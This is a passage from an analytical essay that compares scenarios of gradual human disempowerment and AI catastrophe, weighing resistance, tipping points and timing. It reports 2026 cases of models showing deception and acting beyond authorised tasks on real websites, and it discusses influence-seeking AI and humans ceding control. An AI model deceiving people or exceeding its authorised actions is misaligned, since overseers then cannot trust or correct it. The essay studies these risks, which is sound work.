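The writers he criticises do consider resistance. In *What failure looks like*, popular movements push for reform in the wrong directions, and states that slow down fall behind. Kulveit and colleagues add that automated policing could weaken protest. Some of these answers have much more argument behind them than others.

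Christiano spends only a sentence on the idea that reform would be badly aimed, but the rest of his story supports it. If society has become too complicated for people to understand, they won't know which repair would work. This is an argument against careful reform succeeding, but he only assumes that blunt resistance would fail too, and doesn't explain why a movement would need to know which repair would work. The Luddites could break machines without understanding the textile trade, and voters who wrongly blamed AI for everything might still get their government to close the data centres. Such a crude response would be expensive and might not work, but it could also preserve human control by accident.

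He also gives a single sentence to the states that fall behind. A story that a reader posted under Marius Hobbhahn's *Catastrophe through Chaos* (2025) fills in some of the steps. A country bans automation because its citizens want jobs rather than a basic income, but the jobs don't come back. Countries that kept automating buy up the raw materials and take its export markets, its research companies leave, and its rich residents spend more of their time and money abroad.

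How fast this happens depends on how much AI speeds up growth elsewhere. Suppose a cautious country and its rival start with equal economies, and the cautious country grows by 3% a year. If the rival grows by 10%, its economy will be almost twice as large after ten years. If the rival grows by 30%, its economy will be twice as large after three years and ten times as large after ten. A government might manage the slower divergence through alliances, but the faster one would be much more dangerous. Christiano expects braking states to fall behind "rapidly", which assumes that the divergence is something like the faster case and that the biggest powers don't brake together.

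Jedlička's point about different regimes does not remove this difficulty, because Christiano claims that competition puts countries at a disadvantage for being different. Still, the example of a cautious country that survived might help people elsewhere recognise what they had given up.

The answer about policing has the strongest argument. Unlike human soldiers, automated forces might never refuse an order. Little repression might be needed, since in Granovetter's crowd, police who remove the first rioter in time also stop the other 99. But this argument applies only after the state has automated its forces. Software may replace accountants and lawyers years before machines replace infantry, and during those years protesters would face human soldiers, some with unemployed relatives. Much of the disagreement depends on whether the revolt or the automated army would come first, and neither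 side shows which.

People may also decide that resistance isn't worth it, as the governments do in Critch's story when they decline to fight a civil war over the production web.

### Slow erosion that ends in a blackout

Kasirzadeh's accumulative hypothesis has a climax but doesn't need a revolt. In it, a series of smaller disruptions gradually weakens society's ability to absorb shocks, until a triggering event causes a collapse from which it can't recover. Christiano's correlated automation failure also needs a shock, but it leaves powerful influence-seeking systems behind, while Kasirzadeh's hypothesis doesn't require any AI to seek power.

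Her example, which she calls a "perfect storm", is set in 2040 and combines harms that people usually discuss as separate ethical problems, including manipulation, surveillance and economic instability. AI-generated fakes have made rational public debate nearly impossible. Automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, and the richest 0.1% control over 70% of the world's wealth. The world economy has split into an American and a Chinese bloc. Even mirrors and refrigerators are online, and attackers can link such devices into networks that disrupt power grids.

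Then an AI-driven cyberattack hits power grids on three continents at once. The blackouts bring down financial markets that were already unstable, and people protest and riot. Years of disinformation have left them too divided to help restore order. AI systems in healthcare and communications also begin to fail. Each country is too busy with its own emergency to join a global response, and regional conflicts grow into wars.

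Kasirzadeh takes this reasoning from the study of complex systems, where a small fault can spread through a network. When a power station fails, its neighbours must carry its load. If they have capacity to spare, the lights stay on. If they are already close to their limits, the next one fails too and passes on an even larger load. Whether a fault leads to a brief repair or a continental blackout can therefore depend on how much spare capacity the grid has.

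Jedlička's complaint about feedback is only partly fair to her. She writes that society's capacity to correct itself diminishes, so it must have had some to begin with, and her diagram of the decline allows for local recoveries. The public in her account also resists, but she never considers a protest that succeeds. Resistance only makes things worse, because governments respond with more surveillance and the riots deepen the final collapse.

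The weakest part of her argument is the claim that society could not recover. She considers the objection that earlier civilisations collapsed without ending humanity's prospects, and replies that the modern world is far more interconnected, as COVID-19 demonstrated. Interconnection explains why a collapse might be global, but not why the survivors could never rebuild. The world's economies also recovered from the pandemic's disruption. Her scenario might therefore produce a terrible century without being an existential catastrophe.

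### A quiet threshold and a powder keg

*When Autonomy Breaks* (Krook, 2025) also describes a tipping point, but nothing dramatic has to happen when people reach it. AI simply makes better decisions than humans, so relying on human decisions no longer makes sense. The AI in this account is aligned and acts in humanity's best interests. Krook compares the result to a conservatorship, in which a judge appoints a guardian to run the life of someone who can't run it well themselves.

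Driving shows how people might come to obey AI. Krook cites insurance data in which Waymo's driverless cars had 88% fewer property damage claims and 92% fewer injury claims than human drivers. On those figures, perhaps people should stop driving. But a car clever enough to prevent every kind of harm might refuse to take its owner to a friend's birthday party on a rainy night. As AI overtakes people in medicine, law and other fields, they face the same choice between obeying it and getting worse results. They also lose the skills they no longer practise, which makes deciding for themselves an even worse option. People would start to obey AI in different years in different fields, and nobody would need to announce the change.

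Krook expects little resistance, because people already let software choose their music and their potential partners. Most of this evidence comes from low-stakes choices that people can easily reverse. One study he cites found that people were willing to ask a language model about tax or property law but not about divorce, as one would expect if people guard their more personal decisions. Spears's case also fits poorly with his expectation, since her fans campaigned against the conservatorship and a court ended it. However, she could appeal to people outside the arrangement, which humanity as a whole would be unable to do.

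In *Catastrophe through Chaos*, Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, describes almost the opposite situation, where nearly everyone can see that disaster is close. This is his median scenario if a catastrophe happens. Developers have learned to align AI well enough to make it a huge strategic advantage, but they don't know how to align the superintelligence that will follow within six months to three years. During that period, war, misuse, a power grab by a company or country, and rogue AI all become serious dangers at once. One of them causes an irreversible catastrophe, but he can't predict which.

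Hobbhahn used to expect something closer to Christiano's 2019 story, and his new scenario still has no obvious culprit. Each company and government acts plausibly under the pressure it faces and blames another. Unlike Christiano's whimper, the new scenario has a climax and something close to public recognition. Most citizens know that AI is changing their world and that they can't do much about it, but no movement against AI is strong enough to force drastic action. He says political will, where it exists, is mostly about jobs rather than catastrophe, and politicians are afraid of overregulating a profitable industry. Jedlička would probably reply that anger about jobs is how a powerful movement starts. Hobbhahn leaves some room for this by saying that AI isn't a core issue for most voters "at least in the beginning".

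### How a trigger moves the last chance

In a story with a trigger, society first becomes too fragile to survive a likely shock, and the shock arrives later. In between, people are in danger but can still rebuild. In a fade-out ending, no shock marks the end of that period.

Suppose that from 2035 a society could not survive a major attack on its power grid. The chance of such an attack is 10% each year, and making the grid safe takes five years. If people start at once, they have a 59% chance of finishing before an attack. If they wait until 2040, they need ten years without an attack, and their chance, measured from 2035, falls to 35%. If an attack comes in 2043, before the work is finished, a historian may well say that everything was lost that day, even though the society had been at risk for eight years.

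Kasirzadeh doesn't say when the dangerous period would begin. She leaves open for research which early signs would show that a society was close to the point where its self-correction could no longer contain a crisis. In Hobbhahn's scenario, people have at most a few years between the two dates. Krook's scenario has no shock, so it is much harder to say when the last chance has gone.

A failed revolt is a climactic event only if the rebels had a real chance of winning, and the fighting might look the same whether or not they did. The same question applies to the hidden breakdown in Christiano's 2021 story.

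### Two corrections in 2026

AI companies do sometimes change course. Reuters (September 2026) reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* that OpenAI had shelved the planned October release of its GPT-6.1 Astra model. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's safety chief, said the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests, and the Wall Street Journal reported more deception and trouble staying within authorised tasks. In *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, Anthropic (October 2026) disclosed that its Claude models had taken unintended actions on real websites, including some belonging to American government agencies. The company called the impact minimal but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

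Both are examples of the negative feedback that Jedlička finds missing from gradual stories. They also count somewhat against Hobbhahn's scenario, in which AI systems regularly deceive people and developers keep deploying them because the benefits outweigh the harm. But GPT-6.1 Astra had been due in October, and OpenAI released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI #195* (November 2026).

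Each company was responding to a failure it could see. A model did badly in a test or did something it shouldn't have on a website, so the company had a specific release to delay or a specific kind of access to suspend. Slow losses of influence may never produce such an incident. A ministry might let AI draft a few more of its regulations every year. Each draft would pass its checks, and no alarm would go off when the last official who could have written one retired. The two cases are good evidence that companies act on some visible failures, but they are almost no evidence about how anyone would respond to such a gradual decline.

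Each correction also required only one company to act. Taking back influence over an economy might require many companies and governments to give up profits together, while the AI was working well. The screenwriters' contract is a closer precedent, because it restricted AI across much of an industry before any disaster. But the writers won it while the studios still needed them.
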